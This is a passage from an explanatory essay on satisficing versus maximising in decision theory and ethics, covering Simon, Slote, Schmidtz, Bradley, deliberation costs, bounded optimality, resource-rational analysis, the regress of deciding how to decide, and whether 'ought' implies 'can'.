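Simon thought that sellers without the information would fall back on what he called a more bumbling kind of rationality. They pick a low price at which they can certainly sell by some date, start by asking for much more, and adjust as offers come in. He thought people could do this and that it was "good enough" in many practical situations, though he didn't test how well it works. Artinger and colleagues conclude from a review of more than sixty years of research that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when people know all the outcomes and probabilities. It can do better when they don't, or when nobody can compute the best choice. Some theorists have developed a variant called robust satisficing for such choices.

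Waiting may also cost money. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models an agent who pays a fixed amount for each period of searching. The higher this cost, the lower the best threshold. Unless the cost is so high that the agent should never search at all, the best threshold stays above the average available reward, so a "good enough" reward in this model is better than average.

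### Booking a hotel room

A house seller who cares only about the price has one number to compare with a threshold, but most searches involve more than one criterion. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a woman booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than $150 for a room within five miles of the conference, in a hotel with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

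Using this method, she treats rooms at $149, $100 and $1 as equally cheap and ignores anything missing from her list, such as a rewards programme. She also never lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so she will reject a room without breakfast even if the money saved would buy the best breakfast in town.

She might therefore turn down an excellent $100 room with a rewards programme because it is six miles away, and then book a barely satisfactory one at $149. Thorstad thinks she would probably change her mind if somebody pointed this out, which is a plausible guess about what people would do.

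Her method is still sensible, because comparing every room in the city on every count could take all evening, and with thresholds she will usually find something decent in a few minutes. But it will sometimes lead her to book a room when a better one was available. Thorstad holds that the booking may then be wrong, even though satisficing can be a rational way for her to decide. To say that her booking was right because it met her conditions is to treat satisficing as a standard of rightness rather than a way of searching.

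### Good enough when better is free

The American philosopher Michael Slote proposed such a standard in 1984 for consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Consequentialists have usually said that an act is right only if no available act has better consequences. Critics complain that this is too demanding, because a person on an ordinary income can nearly always do more good by giving more of it away, and so would nearly always be doing wrong. Slote's alternative, satisficing consequentialism, counts an act as right if its consequences are good enough, even when better ones were available.

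Slote applied the same idea to choices that affect only the chooser. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) he imagined someone at work, neither hungry nor full, with a fridge of free snacks beside the desk. The person would enjoy a snack but doesn't feel the need for one, and goes without. Slote saw nothing irrational in this. It is a kind of moderation, and he thought that people who are content with enough have a reasonable attitude to life. He wrote that somebody bent on getting the most out of every situation will "take pains and suffer anxieties" that a more casual person avoids.

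In Slote's hardest case, another house sale, the owner sets an asking price she considers satisfactory, although she could get more with no extra delay or uncertainty. When asked why she doesn't seek more, she says the price is good enough for her.

Thorstad finds this hard to accept, and suspects it seems reasonable only because readers don't fully imagine the case. In real life, a higher price usually means a slower or less certain sale, or greedy relatives wanting a share. Without these drawbacks, the owner is turning down free money. If she has no use for it, she could give it to charity. If she thinks the buyer would put the money to better use, the lower price has the better outcome and she is still maximising.

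*We Are Optimizers* distinguishes instrumental satisficers, who stop searching because the time saved is useful for something else, from genuine satisficers, who would stop even if it weren't. Only genuine satisficers disagree with maximising as a standard, and convincing examples of them are hard to find. Whatever makes it sensible to stop, such as peace of mind or an evening with the family, is a benefit and belongs in the calculation, and the perfectionist's anxieties belong there too.

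The snack is a better example for Slote than the house, since there is no obvious benefit in going without a snack. But in *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) separates moderation, which concerns how much a person wants, from satisficing, which concerns how they go about getting it. Someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty might stop at the first scheme that would work, making them a satisficer with immoderate wants. Someone with modest wants might take great care to satisfy them as well as possible. On this account, the person who leaves the snacks alone may simply not want one.

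Slote can reply that the person would be slightly better off with the snack, wanted or not. That depends on what "better" means. If utility is strength of desire, as many decision theorists take it to be, then someone who doesn't want the snack loses no utility by skipping it. Slote therefore needs a measure of how well a person's life goes that doesn't depend on what the person wants. Moral philosophers often have one, and some of them would agree that the snack makes the afternoon go better. But someone could accept this and still hold that the person chose rationally, because skipping the snack did not lower the person's expected utility as decision theorists understand it.

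### Preventing better outcomes

The objections are more serious in ethics, because other people bear the loss. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of the theory permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

Suppose a rescue crew is about to bring up all five trapped miners, and a bystander jams the lift after the fourth. If rescuing four out of five is good enough, a satisficing theory implies that jamming the lift is right. The same follows if the threshold is a share of the best available outcome, such as 80%. A threshold of five would rule out jamming the lift, but it would require the best outcome, so the theory would no longer be one of satisficing.

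The problem is that the threshold depends only on how good the outcome is. It doesn't distinguish a person who fails to do more good because it would require a great sacrifice from one who makes an effort to do less. The first kind of case originally made satisficing attractive, since it seems excessive to require people to give away most of their income.

An obvious repair is to allow less than the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice. Bradley argues that such repairs fail too. One possible problem is that refusing a bribe can count as a sacrifice. If somebody has offered the bystander $10 to jam the lift, leaving it alone means giving up $10. The theory could count only bigger sacrifices, but then somebody could offer a bigger bribe, and most people would still think it wrong to take it.

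Chappell (2017) proposes a different repair, starting from the idea that people need a good reason to settle for a worse outcome and that the burden of doing better can be such a reason. So the theory should limit how much willpower it can require of anyone, and require people to do the most good they can within that limit. Those who choose to go beyond the limit must also do the most good they can for the effort they are making. Jamming the lift takes at least as much effort as standing by and does less good, so the theory forbids it.

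This deals with gratuitous harm in ordinary cases, but willpower is an awkward measure. Suppose the bystander hates the fifth miner so much that leaving the lift alone would take more willpower than the theory can require. The theory then seems to permit jamming the lift. Raising the limit would rule this out, but it would also make the theory more demanding for everyone else.

Chappell's version differs greatly from Slote's. It applies "enough" to effort rather than to the amount of good, and it requires people to do the most good they can with a given amount of effort. It would therefore not justify the owner in turning down free money, assuming that asking for more would be no harder for her.

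### Narrow aims within larger ones

Schmidtz defends satisficing differently, without claiming that it is right to choose a good-enough option when a better one is just as easy to get. People have aims within aims. Someone might want better clothes in order to look smarter, in order to get promoted, in order to have a good career, as part of having a good life. Schmidtz calls the best achievable result for one of these narrower aims a local optimum, and the best achievable life as a whole a global optimum. Seeking one local optimum after another would be a poor way to reach the global one, because the perfect wardrobe would use up time and money needed for other aims.

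An agent who wants the best life overall often has reason to satisfice. In choosing toothpaste, for example, the gap between a satisfactory brand and the best one hardly matters. Schmidtz accepts Slote's remark about pains and anxieties, but thinks it counts against local optimising and not against optimising as such.

Schmidtz thinks satisficing is not just optimising under another name, because the two rules stop a search for different reasons. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser carries on to the end of the counter, or stops when the likely gain from looking further isn't worth the effort. They may end up with the same meal, but only the optimiser needs to estimate how likely a better one is further along. Treating every satisficer as a secret optimiser credits people with calculations that they often don't perform and couldn't.

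Schmidtz also suggests that people who know exactly what they want should usually set a threshold, while people who know their options well but don't quite know what they want should look around and take what they like best. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had once listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote. Schmidtz also allows for changing course, since someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may conclude that they set the threshold too low.

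This is a defence of satisficing during a search. When the options are already known and ranked, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of choosing a worse one, however satisfactory. Philip Pettit, who replied to Slote in 1984, took a similar position. He accepted that a policy of satisficing could serve an agent's larger aims, but thought it irrational to choose the option one judges worse when both are available.

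### Limited capacity and the standard of rightness

Although "good enough" is easier to achieve than "best", people's limits need not support the weaker standard of choice, because a rule for searching can also accommodate those limits. Thorstad mentions a shopper in front of a shelf of artisanal vinegars. If choosing rationally means choosing the best, the shopper seems to face either half an hour of comparing labels or a substantial risk of choosing wrongly. Calling any decent vinegar the right choice would solve that problem, but so would a search rule of taking the first decent bottle. Following that rule is compatible with saying that another bottle would have been better.

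The cases that separate the two ideas have little to do with limited capacity. Slote's house owner knows that she could get more money without effort. A mind with unlimited time and computing power would need the same justification for refusing the extra money in her position.

One of the strongest arguments for accepting less than the best involves an agent with unlimited time. In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves every day forever. Whatever day they choose to drink it, a later day would have been better, but if they always wait, they never drink it. It seems reasonable to open the bottle once the wine is very good. The reason is that there is no best day, so being better at calculating wouldn't help them find one.

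A weaker standard does not always put the right choice within reach either. For some problems, nobody knows an efficient way to guarantee even a rough approximation to the best answer. If a rule can't require what people are unable to work out, then it can't require a good-enough answer to such a problem any more than it can require the best one. In Simon's model, the aspiration level drops when people fail to meet it, which is useful in a search because it keeps them from looking forever. But if a standard of rightness dropped in the same way, people could make their choices right by giving up sooner.

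Suppose the woman going to the conference has booked her $149 room, and a friend then tells her about the $100 one. She agrees that it is better, even with the extra mile, and she can cancel her booking for free. Her limited time was a good reason to stop looking, but it gives her no reason to keep the worse room.

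## Counting the cost of thinking, and the regress that follows

The argument that maximising takes too much time and effort generalises from cases like the hotel booking. A better room probably wouldn't have been worth another hour of the woman's searching, so a rule requiring her to find the best room seems mistaken.

Defenders of maximising reply that this is itself an argument about expected utility. Looking for another hour and stopping now are both options, and anyone who recommends stopping because it saves more than it loses has compared the two and picked the better one, as a maximiser would.

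### Putting the cost into the sum

I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed the accomplice in the bet on π, was one of the first to draw attention to the time and effort that thinking takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed in 1952 that real people have an interest in limiting the time and effort they spend following the rules of rational behaviour. He later distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from "type II" rationality, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

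In 1961 the economist George Stigler applied the idea to people comparing prices. Suppose half the shops in a city sell a washing machine for $500 and half sell it for $400, and each call for a quote costs the buyer $10 worth of time. A buyer who makes one call pays $450 on average. The lowest quote averages $425 with two calls, $412.50 with three and $406.25 with four. The third call therefore saves $12.50 on average, which is more than it costs, but the fourth saves only $6.25. A buyer who has to fix the number of calls in advance should make three.

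The buyer can do better by ringing shops until one quotes $400. That takes two calls on average, so the machine and the calls together cost $420, compared with $442.50 if she always makes three calls. Both plans take the cost of searching into account, but she can use the better one only if she thinks of it. She also has to know roughly what the shops charge, which is the same difficulty Simon's house seller had in setting a threshold.

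Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, draws a conclusion less favourable to maximisers from a supermarket trip. David takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is leaking or badly dented. He checks the date on the milk, because the shop sometimes has bottles side by side with dates ten days apart. He opens the egg carton to look for cracks but doesn't turn it over, because the eggs fell out the one time he tried. A can at the back of the shelf may be a slightly better bet than the one he takes. Weatherson thinks David is right to ignore this, and that rational people therefore don't maximise expected utility but give some of it up for a way of deciding that takes less effort.

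A type II maximiser would give David the same advice. The disagreement is over what his options are. He may well fail to maximise if they are the individual cans, but if they are ways of choosing a can, taking the nearest one may have the highest expected utility once his time is counted. The argument that deliberation takes time therefore succeeds against a rule that tells people to work out which can is best and then take it. It doesn't refute a rule that takes their time into account, though such a rule is useful to them only if they have some idea of how much they would gain by thinking more.

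### What a calculation is worth

The value of a computation is the expected gain from choosing after it instead of before it, minus its cost:

value = (expected utility of choosing once the result is in) − (expected utility of the best choice now) − cost

The same formula applies to gathering information. For Ana, the job at the established firm has an expected utility of 56 and the job at the start-up has 55. Suppose an accountant could tell her for certain whether the start-up will grow. If it will, she takes the start-up job and gets 100. If it won't, she joins the firm and gets 56. She thinks both answers are equally likely, so her expected utility if she hears the answer before choosing is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56 = 78, which is 22 more than the 56 she can expect now.

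Suppose instead that Ana could spend a weekend refining her estimate of the start-up's chances, and expects to end up at 48% or 52% with equal probability. At 48% she would join the firm anyway. At 52% the start-up has an expected utility of 56.8, so she would switch and gain 0.8. The expected gain from refining her estimate is therefore only 0.4, excluding the loss of the weekend.

The gap between the two jobs is one point in both cases, but the value of further thought depends on how likely it is to change Ana's mind and how much she would gain if it did. People sometimes advise against agonising over a close decision because the options are nearly as good as each other, which is good advice about the weekend but terrible advice about the accountant.

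If the cost is zero, the value can't be negative, because in the worst case Ana can ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. Good published a proof of this for information in 1967, under the standard assumptions of decision theory. The lore around this principle, as Wheeler describes it in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that a rational person never turns down free information, and that anyone who seems to have good reason to do so must be facing a hidden cost.

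Thinking often means imagining how things might turn out. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. She imagines the traffic, and takes the bridge if she pictures it flowing better there. The researchers call each imagined scene a sample, and assume that how often she imagines each possibility roughly matches its probability, given what she knows.

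Suppose everything the driver knows implies a 90% chance that the bridge is quicker, but she hasn't worked this out. If she goes by a single sample, she will choose the bridge 90% of the time and be right in 90% of those cases. She will choose the tunnel the other 10% of the time and be right in 10% of those. Her chance of being right is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An exact calculation would always send her over the bridge, and she would be right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the guess. Agrawal and Danks give the same two figures in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*. If each right answer is worth $1, the exact calculation earns 8 cents more than the guess on average, so it is worth doing only if its extra cost is below 8 cents.

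She could also take several samples and go with the majority. Three samples raise her chance of being right to 87.8%, and five to 89.3%. Two are no better than one, because if they disagree she has to toss a coin. Whether the extra samples are worthwhile depends on how quickly she can produce them. Vul and colleagues imagine someone who has 100 seconds to make as many decisions as possible, when acting on each decision takes one second. For a probability of 90%, with $1 for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the expected earnings are as follows.

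| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Earnings if a sample takes 1 second | Earnings if it takes 0.1 seconds | Earnings if it takes 0.01 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guess) | 50% | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | 82% | $41.00 | $74.55 | $81.19 |
| 3 | 87.8% | $21.94 | $67.51 | $85.20 |
| 5 | 89.3% | $14.89 | $59.54 | $85.06 |

When taking a sample takes as long as acting, the best policy is to guess without sampling and make as many decisions as possible. Even when acting takes a hundred times as long as sampling, three samples are enough. Vul and colleagues get similar results when they average over all the probabilities that the better answer might have. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

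These results depend heavily on the assumption that samples are accurate and take little computation to draw. Anyone who could quickly draw accurate samples for any problem could also estimate any probability by drawing many samples and counting. Dagum and Luby's proof about Bayesian networks means that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this in every case. So for some problems, even the driver's first imagined scene would take too much computation or come from the wrong distribution.

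### Optimising the program

The problem with ignoring the time that thinking takes is especially obvious in a machine that has to act on time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program with what they call calculative rationality. It always finds the right move eventually but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it will lose every game on time.

Russell and Subramanian doubt that type II rationality solves the problem. As they interpret Good, a type II chess player carries out whichever sequence of calculations leads to the best move within the time allowed. Some short sequence probably does, but finding it requires a second layer of calculation, which may be harder than the chess problem itself and also uses up the player's time.

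They propose to optimise the program instead of the move or the calculation. Take a particular machine M, and let L be the set of all programs it can run. The machine will have to work in one of several environments, and environment E has probability p(E). V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens if M runs program l in E, including any delays while it computes. The value of the program is its average over the environments:

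V(l) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

A program is bounded-optimal if its V(l) is at least as high as that of any other program in L. This makes it the best program that a given machine can run in a given range of environments. If the machine's memory is finite, at least one such program always exists, because the machine can run only a finite number of programs and one of them must have the highest score. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of these plays tournament chess as well as or better than all the others, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

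They do find the best program for a much simpler job. A mail-sorting machine reads the handwritten code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and letters arrive at irregular intervals. The designer has a set of neural networks for reading the codes, and the slower ones are more accurate. The machine runs some of them in order and, when the next letter arrives, acts on the most accurate answer it has.

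To see why the order matters, suppose one network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, while another takes 6 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine gets no credit for a letter it hasn't read by then. With the quick network alone, the machine sorts 0.9 × 60% = 54% of letters correctly. With the slow one alone, it sorts 0.4 × 95% = 38%, because the next letter interrupts it 60% of the time. If it runs the quick one and then the slow one, it has the quick network's answer after 1 second and the slow one's after 7, and sorts 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 64.5% correctly.

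Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could use forty networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did around 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. When the deadline is known in advance, a sequence has no advantage, and the designer should install the most accurate network that finishes in time.

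The designer decides in advance whether the sorter should keep computing, based on the accuracy and speed of each network and the pattern of arrivals, so the sorter never has to make that decision. Russell and Subramanian's method for finding the best sequence would take on the order of a million steps for forty networks. A computer can do this easily, and the designer has to run it only once for a machine that may sort millions of letters.

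This answers the argument that thinking takes time and effort very well for mail sorters. But the proof covers only sequences built from the networks supplied, and the designer has to know how often each kind of letter and delay will occur. Ana had no such designer, and she gets job offers of a kind she has never seen before.

### Resource-rational analysis

Some cognitive scientists nevertheless study people as if they might be close to bounded-optimal. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe the method, called resource-rational analysis, in a 2020 review. A researcher describes a problem some part of the mind has to solve, lists the procedures a brain could plausibly use and the resources each would need, and works out which best balances performance against resource use. The researcher then compares that procedure with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.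 Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the balance as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where π is a procedure, U is how well it performs and C measures the resources it uses.

A 2006 study of everyday predictions by Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum has become a test case. They asked people to predict, for example, the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Other questions covered the lengths of poems and films, box-office takings, human lifespans, the reigns of pharaohs and time served in the US House of Representatives. They collected the true distribution for each quantity and calculated the best prediction from it. The median answer was close to the best prediction in most cases, as if people knew the distribution and had reasoned correctly from it.

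Vul and colleagues show that individual answers were spread out in nearly the same way as the true baking times of cakes that are still in the oven after 45 minutes. An answer that was twice as probable came up about twice as often. If everybody had worked out the best prediction, their answers would have clustered around it. The spread is what one would expect if each person thought of one or two cakes and reported what came to mind. The match wasn't perfect, and predictions of life spans were less spread out than they should have been.

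The spread could also arise because people know different things about cakes. A keen baker and someone who lives on takeaways would give different answers even if both reasoned perfectly. Vul and colleagues also discuss an experiment that avoids this problem, because the participants learned the material in the laboratory, studying examples of two categories of object before sorting new ones. The proportion who put each new object in the first category was almost exactly the probability that an ideal reasoner would give it. But unlike an ideal reasoner, each of more than 100 individuals seemed to have adopted one or a few possible rules and applied them to all seven test objects, with the more probable rules being more popular.

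People seem to rely on very few samples in some tasks, but these studies didn't measure how much time or effort an extra sample would have taken, so they don't show that using so few was the best people could do. Some of the evidence that people limit their sampling sensibly comes from studies with higher stakes. Agrawal and Danks cite several in which people came closer to always choosing the likelier answer when more money depended on it, as they should if a sample takes the same effort but a right answer is worth more.

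The same approach can make sense of some apparent biases. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, suggest that our tendency to think of dramatic events too easily may be a good use of limited time. Agrawal and Danks illustrate this with Russian roulette, giving the thrill of surviving a utility of 1 and death a utility of minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would imagine surviving five times out of six. Even after ten samples, they would have a 16% chance of never having imagined death, and so of deciding to play. Lieder and colleagues propose that people sample outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by their distance from the average outcome, and then correct for the distortion. For this gamble, death would come up in half the samples, and the chance of missing it in all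 ten would be less than one in a thousand.

This explanation is attractive, but it also shows why critics find the method too flexible. The researcher calls people's thinking a low-effort approximation to the best answer whether they imagine possibilities in proportion to their probability or imagine extreme ones too often. With enough freedom to choose how much effort or discomfort to attribute to each option, a researcher could make any behaviour come out as optimal. For example, a man who keeps his life savings in a drawer counts as maximising if the researcher assumes that he finds it unbearable to telephone the bank.

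Icard replies that researchers do often estimate the cost from the behaviour they are trying to explain, but they have to apply the same rate to every procedure, which limits what they can explain. Suppose the driver uses one sample when a right answer is worth $1, and a researcher explains this by saying that each sample costs her 3 cents. At that price, one sample is slightly better than three. But she should then take five samples when a right answer is worth $10, and her accuracy should rise from 82% to 89.3%. If it stays at 82%, the explanation has failed, and raising the price to 30 cents to fit the result would not explain her behaviour.

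A fixed rate gives less protection against the choice of what to count as a cost or which procedures to include. To show that people are rational and not just predictable, a researcher also needs evidence about the cost that doesn't come from the choices themselves. For example, timing the driver might show that she needs half a second to picture the traffic. Without such evidence, the claim that she did the best she could, given her costs, adds little to a description of what she did.

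### Deciding how to decide

In all the accounts so far, someone weighs the cost of thinking, whether the buyer, the designer or the researcher. But weighing that cost is itself thinking, so it has a cost too.

Savage suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, and his bet on a digit of π shows the problem. If Ana gives her digit a probability of one tenth, calculating it first would let her buy the $2 ticket only when it wins $10. She would gain $8 one time in ten, so the calculation is worth 80 cents before costs. But someone who complied fully with the axioms of probability would already be certain of the digit and would gain nothing by calculating it. So a maximiser who values the calculation at 80 cents has to give up part of the theory that defines maximising.

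The regress is a separate difficulty, and would arise even if the previous one were solved. Thorstad introduces it with a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest version of the problem, the options are amounts of money. But the person can also choose how to decide, for example by using a rule of thumb or building a spreadsheet. If thinking has a cost, a full description of the problem should include those options. The person can also choose how to choose between the rule of thumb and the spreadsheet, and so on. Each new version improves on the one before in the same way that the second improved on the first, so there seems to be no good reason to stop at any level.

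The driver's 8 cents illustrates the difficulty. We knew that an exact calculation was worth 8 cents more than a guess only because we knew the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, and if the driver knew them, she wouldn't need the calculation. She can avoid this problem by treating the decision as one of many. If the better answer's probability is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, one sample is right two thirds of the time on average and an exact calculation three quarters of the time. She can use the difference, about 8.3 cents, as a standing limit on what to spend on calculating without knowing anything about today's traffic, but somebody still had to decide that the limit was worth working out.

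Many people have concluded that optimising is incompatible with counting the cost of thought. Icard traces this conclusion to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949. Others have tried to find a place where the regress ends.

Economists have looked for an end to the regress at the far end of the series. Thorstad describes a 1991 result by Barton Lipman, in which the sequence of ever richer decision problems converges on a limit, a final problem that includes every option at every level. A rational agent takes the best option in that problem, which might be to save 10% of her salary or to use a particular rule of thumb. This ends the regress, but usually only after more levels than even an infinite list could hold. The final problem is so remote from anything a person could consider that it is hard to see why its solution should settle what she ought to do with her pension.

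Another approach, which Thorstad attributes to a 2000 paper by Philippe Mongin, is to show that every problem above a certain level leads to the same act, so the person can stop at that level. But Mongin found that this works only for ways of deliberating that produce the same act whatever the facts are. Ana could escape the regress this way by resolving to join the established firm regardless of what she learns about either job.

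Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, proposed in 1983 that the agent should stop at some level and act, using satisficing. Thorstad agrees that people have to stop somewhere but denies that satisficing explains why they may stop. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. A satisficer also has to set an aspiration level and decide what order to look at the options in and when to lower the level, and can deliberate about all of these. As in the house sale, a level set far too high can be costly, so a seller could reasonably spend an afternoon choosing it, and would then need to decide whether an afternoon was too long.

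Elster can reply that a person may have an aspiration level without ever having chosen it. A seller might, out of habit, ask for whatever her neighbour got. The habit would stop the regress, but so would a habit of listing the costs and benefits for ten minutes and then deciding. The reply also leaves open whether her habit is a good one.

Icard and others answer that last question by taking the view of an outside observer. A tennis coach may judge that a player returns serve better when she doesn't think about her grip. The coach has compared the benefits and drawbacks of thinking, but the player doesn't have to, and would play worse if she tried. In the same way, we can assess a person's way of deciding by weighing its results against the time and effort it takes, without requiring the person to make that comparison. Agrawal and Danks likewise say that people only approximate the value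 of further thought, using methods that must themselves take little time and effort. They leave open what those methods are and whether they come from learning or evolution.

In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) tested one such method on software agents that edit code. The agent makes a quick guess at how much of a project it needs to read, tries the smallest edit that might work, and reads more only if the edit fails a check. In a simulation with 121 tasks, this method and its strongest rival both succeeded every time, but this method's cost was 85% lower. The agent doesn't deliberate about whether to improve its first guess, because a failed check triggers more reading. The method would be less useful to Ana, who won't find out for three years whether she chose the right job.

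Bounded optimality is a version of the outside answer with a precise stopping point. It compares all the programs that the machine can run. These already include a program that spends a tenth of its time deciding how to use the rest, and one that adds another layer on top of that. The comparison therefore accounts for every level at once, and the regress ends there.

That settles which program is best, but not how anyone could find it. Someone trying to write the best program for a machine has to decide how long to keep improving it. Icard cites work by Iris van Rooij and colleagues showing that finding the strategy that best balances results against effort is often as hard as the task it is meant for. Patricia Rich and colleagues later argued that evolution can't be relied on to find it either. The outside answers therefore stop the regress by no longer offering guidance at the moment of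 choice. Ana may learn from these answers, years later, that she would have done better to think less. She can then try to form better habits, but she can't use these answers to decide whether to think for another hour today.

Thorstad accepts the levels but denies that they form a single problem. On his account, how much to save, how to decide how much to save, and how to choose a way of deciding are separate questions. Each has its own best answer, whether or not the retirement saver has solved the others. At the twelfth level, the right answer is probably to do nothing, since thinking at that level would take far more effort than the benefit could justify. On many views of rational agency, she doesn't even face the twelfth level, because she can't respond to reasons at that level. At the levels she does face, she still need not reason about her own reasoning, since a feeling that an answer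 came too easily may be enough to make her check it.

Of the replies that stop the regress, this one requires the least of the person deciding. But the answers at different levels need not agree, so a person can be right about how to decide, and right to stop thinking about it, and still make the wrong choice.

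## Standards for acts and methods for deciding

The argument from inability starts from the fact that people often can't work out which option is best. This counts against maximising only if we add a normative premise, that a correct rule must be one people are able to follow. "Follow" can mean using a rule to decide what to do, or just acting as the rule requires. A cook can't follow a recipe without knowing what is in it, but a driver stuck behind a lorry can keep to a speed limit she has never seen. The premise is plausible if maximising is a method for deciding, like a recipe, but much less plausible if it is a standard for acts, like a speed limit.

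### Opening a safe without the combination

Suppose a safe opens when someone dials 448-961-5237. The philosopher Erik Carlson used this example in a debate that Andrić (2016) examines. Anyone can dial those ten digits, but a person who doesn't know the combination would have to pick it from ten billion possibilities. In one sense that person can open the safe, because they can do something that would open it, but most people would say they can't.

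The answer matters because the argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with Beth, who finds a ten-ton truck pinning Abe to the ground. She can't lift it, so it seems false that she ought to. But the person at the safe could easily dial the right number if they knew it.

Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues against the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. She argues that ignorance alone can make someone unable to do something. For example, she cannot beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov because she doesn't know which moves would win, although she is able to make each of them. She thinks people are generally in the same position with regard to producing the best consequences. If she is right, and "ought" implies "can", the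 view is false.

The way people ordinarily speak supports her view. Andrić borrows Eric Wiland's example of writing an article that explains how to cure AIDS. Anyone who can type is able to press the right keys in the right order, but nobody would say that they can write the article, or that they do wrong by not writing it.

Andrić replies that if a certain series of moves would have the best consequences, the view requires Howard-Snyder to make those moves, which she can do. It doesn't give anyone a second duty to perform an act called "producing the best consequences". The fact that the moves would have the best consequences only explains why she ought to make them. Howard-Snyder had objected that this turns the view into a huge list of unrelated duties, such as moving a pawn, checking one's email or taking two steps to the left. Andrić answers that the duties are related because the same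 fact about consequences explains each of them.

This makes the view compatible with the wording of "ought implies can", but perhaps not with the reasons people believe it. Howard-Snyder thinks that to say someone ought to do something is to make them responsible for doing it, and it would be unfair to blame her for losing to Karpov. It would be just as unfair to blame her for not making the winning moves. In a later book chapter, Andrić argues that the reasons behind the principle count against the view he had defended against her argument.

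A defender of maximising can avoid this by denying that every "ought" carries blame. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, separates a weak sense, in which the right option is simply the best one available, from a strong sense, in which taking it is also an obligation. In the strong sense, the best option may not be right if it is so burdensome that we wouldn't blame someone for refusing it.

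Some standards seem independent of what people can do. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee have argued this about belief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with a woman who is psychologically unable to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime. Her evidence may still support believing that he is guilty. According to the encyclopedia, the same might not be true of acts.

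If "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to work out the best option when they can't, because working it out is itself something people do. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares reasoning that is beyond our powers to lifting a five-ton boulder by hand. This counts against the version of maximising that tells people to calculate the best option in every decision, but the best option may still be the one they ought to take.

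### The winning lottery ticket

Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, thinks a standard which people can't apply is mistaken even if they can do what it requires. He imagines that he is about to go to the cinema when he realises he could spend the money on a lottery ticket, win a million dollars and give it to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets are unsold, the winning number is 4711, and buyers may choose their number, so he can ask for the winning ticket. If he ought to do whatever will have the best consequences, he ought to buy that ticket, and going to the cinema is wrong.

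Bergström finds this absurd, because moral norms are for guiding action and this one can't guide him. He proposes a stronger principle than "ought implies can". If someone ought to do something, the act must have a feature that makes it the thing to do, and the person must be able to know, or have good reason to believe, that it has that feature.

His example is much less of a problem for expected utility theory. If all he knows is that one of the ten thousand tickets will win, then each has an expected prize of $100, and ticket 4711 is no better than 4712. The theory might still imply that he should skip the film and buy a ticket, but not that he should buy the winning one.

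Other, independent reasons support judging acts by what a person could expect. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, discuss a well-known case about miners. In the usual version, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts. A rescuer has no idea which shaft they are in and has only enough sandbags to keep floodwater out of one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one saves nobody. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water spreads out and drowns only one miner. Blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, whereas blocking neither saves nine. The rescuer should therefore block neither, despite knowing that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

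However, judging acts by expected utility does not solve the problem of calculation. Suppose the owner of the safe has left a note saying that the combination is the ten digits of π starting at the billionth decimal place. A visitor with a pencil now has all the relevant information but still can't work out the combination. As in Savage's bet on π, standard decision theory gives the true digits a probability of 1, so dialling them has the highest expected utility. The visitor is able to dial them despite not knowing what they are. The argument from inability is mainly about cases like this, so defenders of maximising need a further reply.

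### What makes acts right and how people should decide

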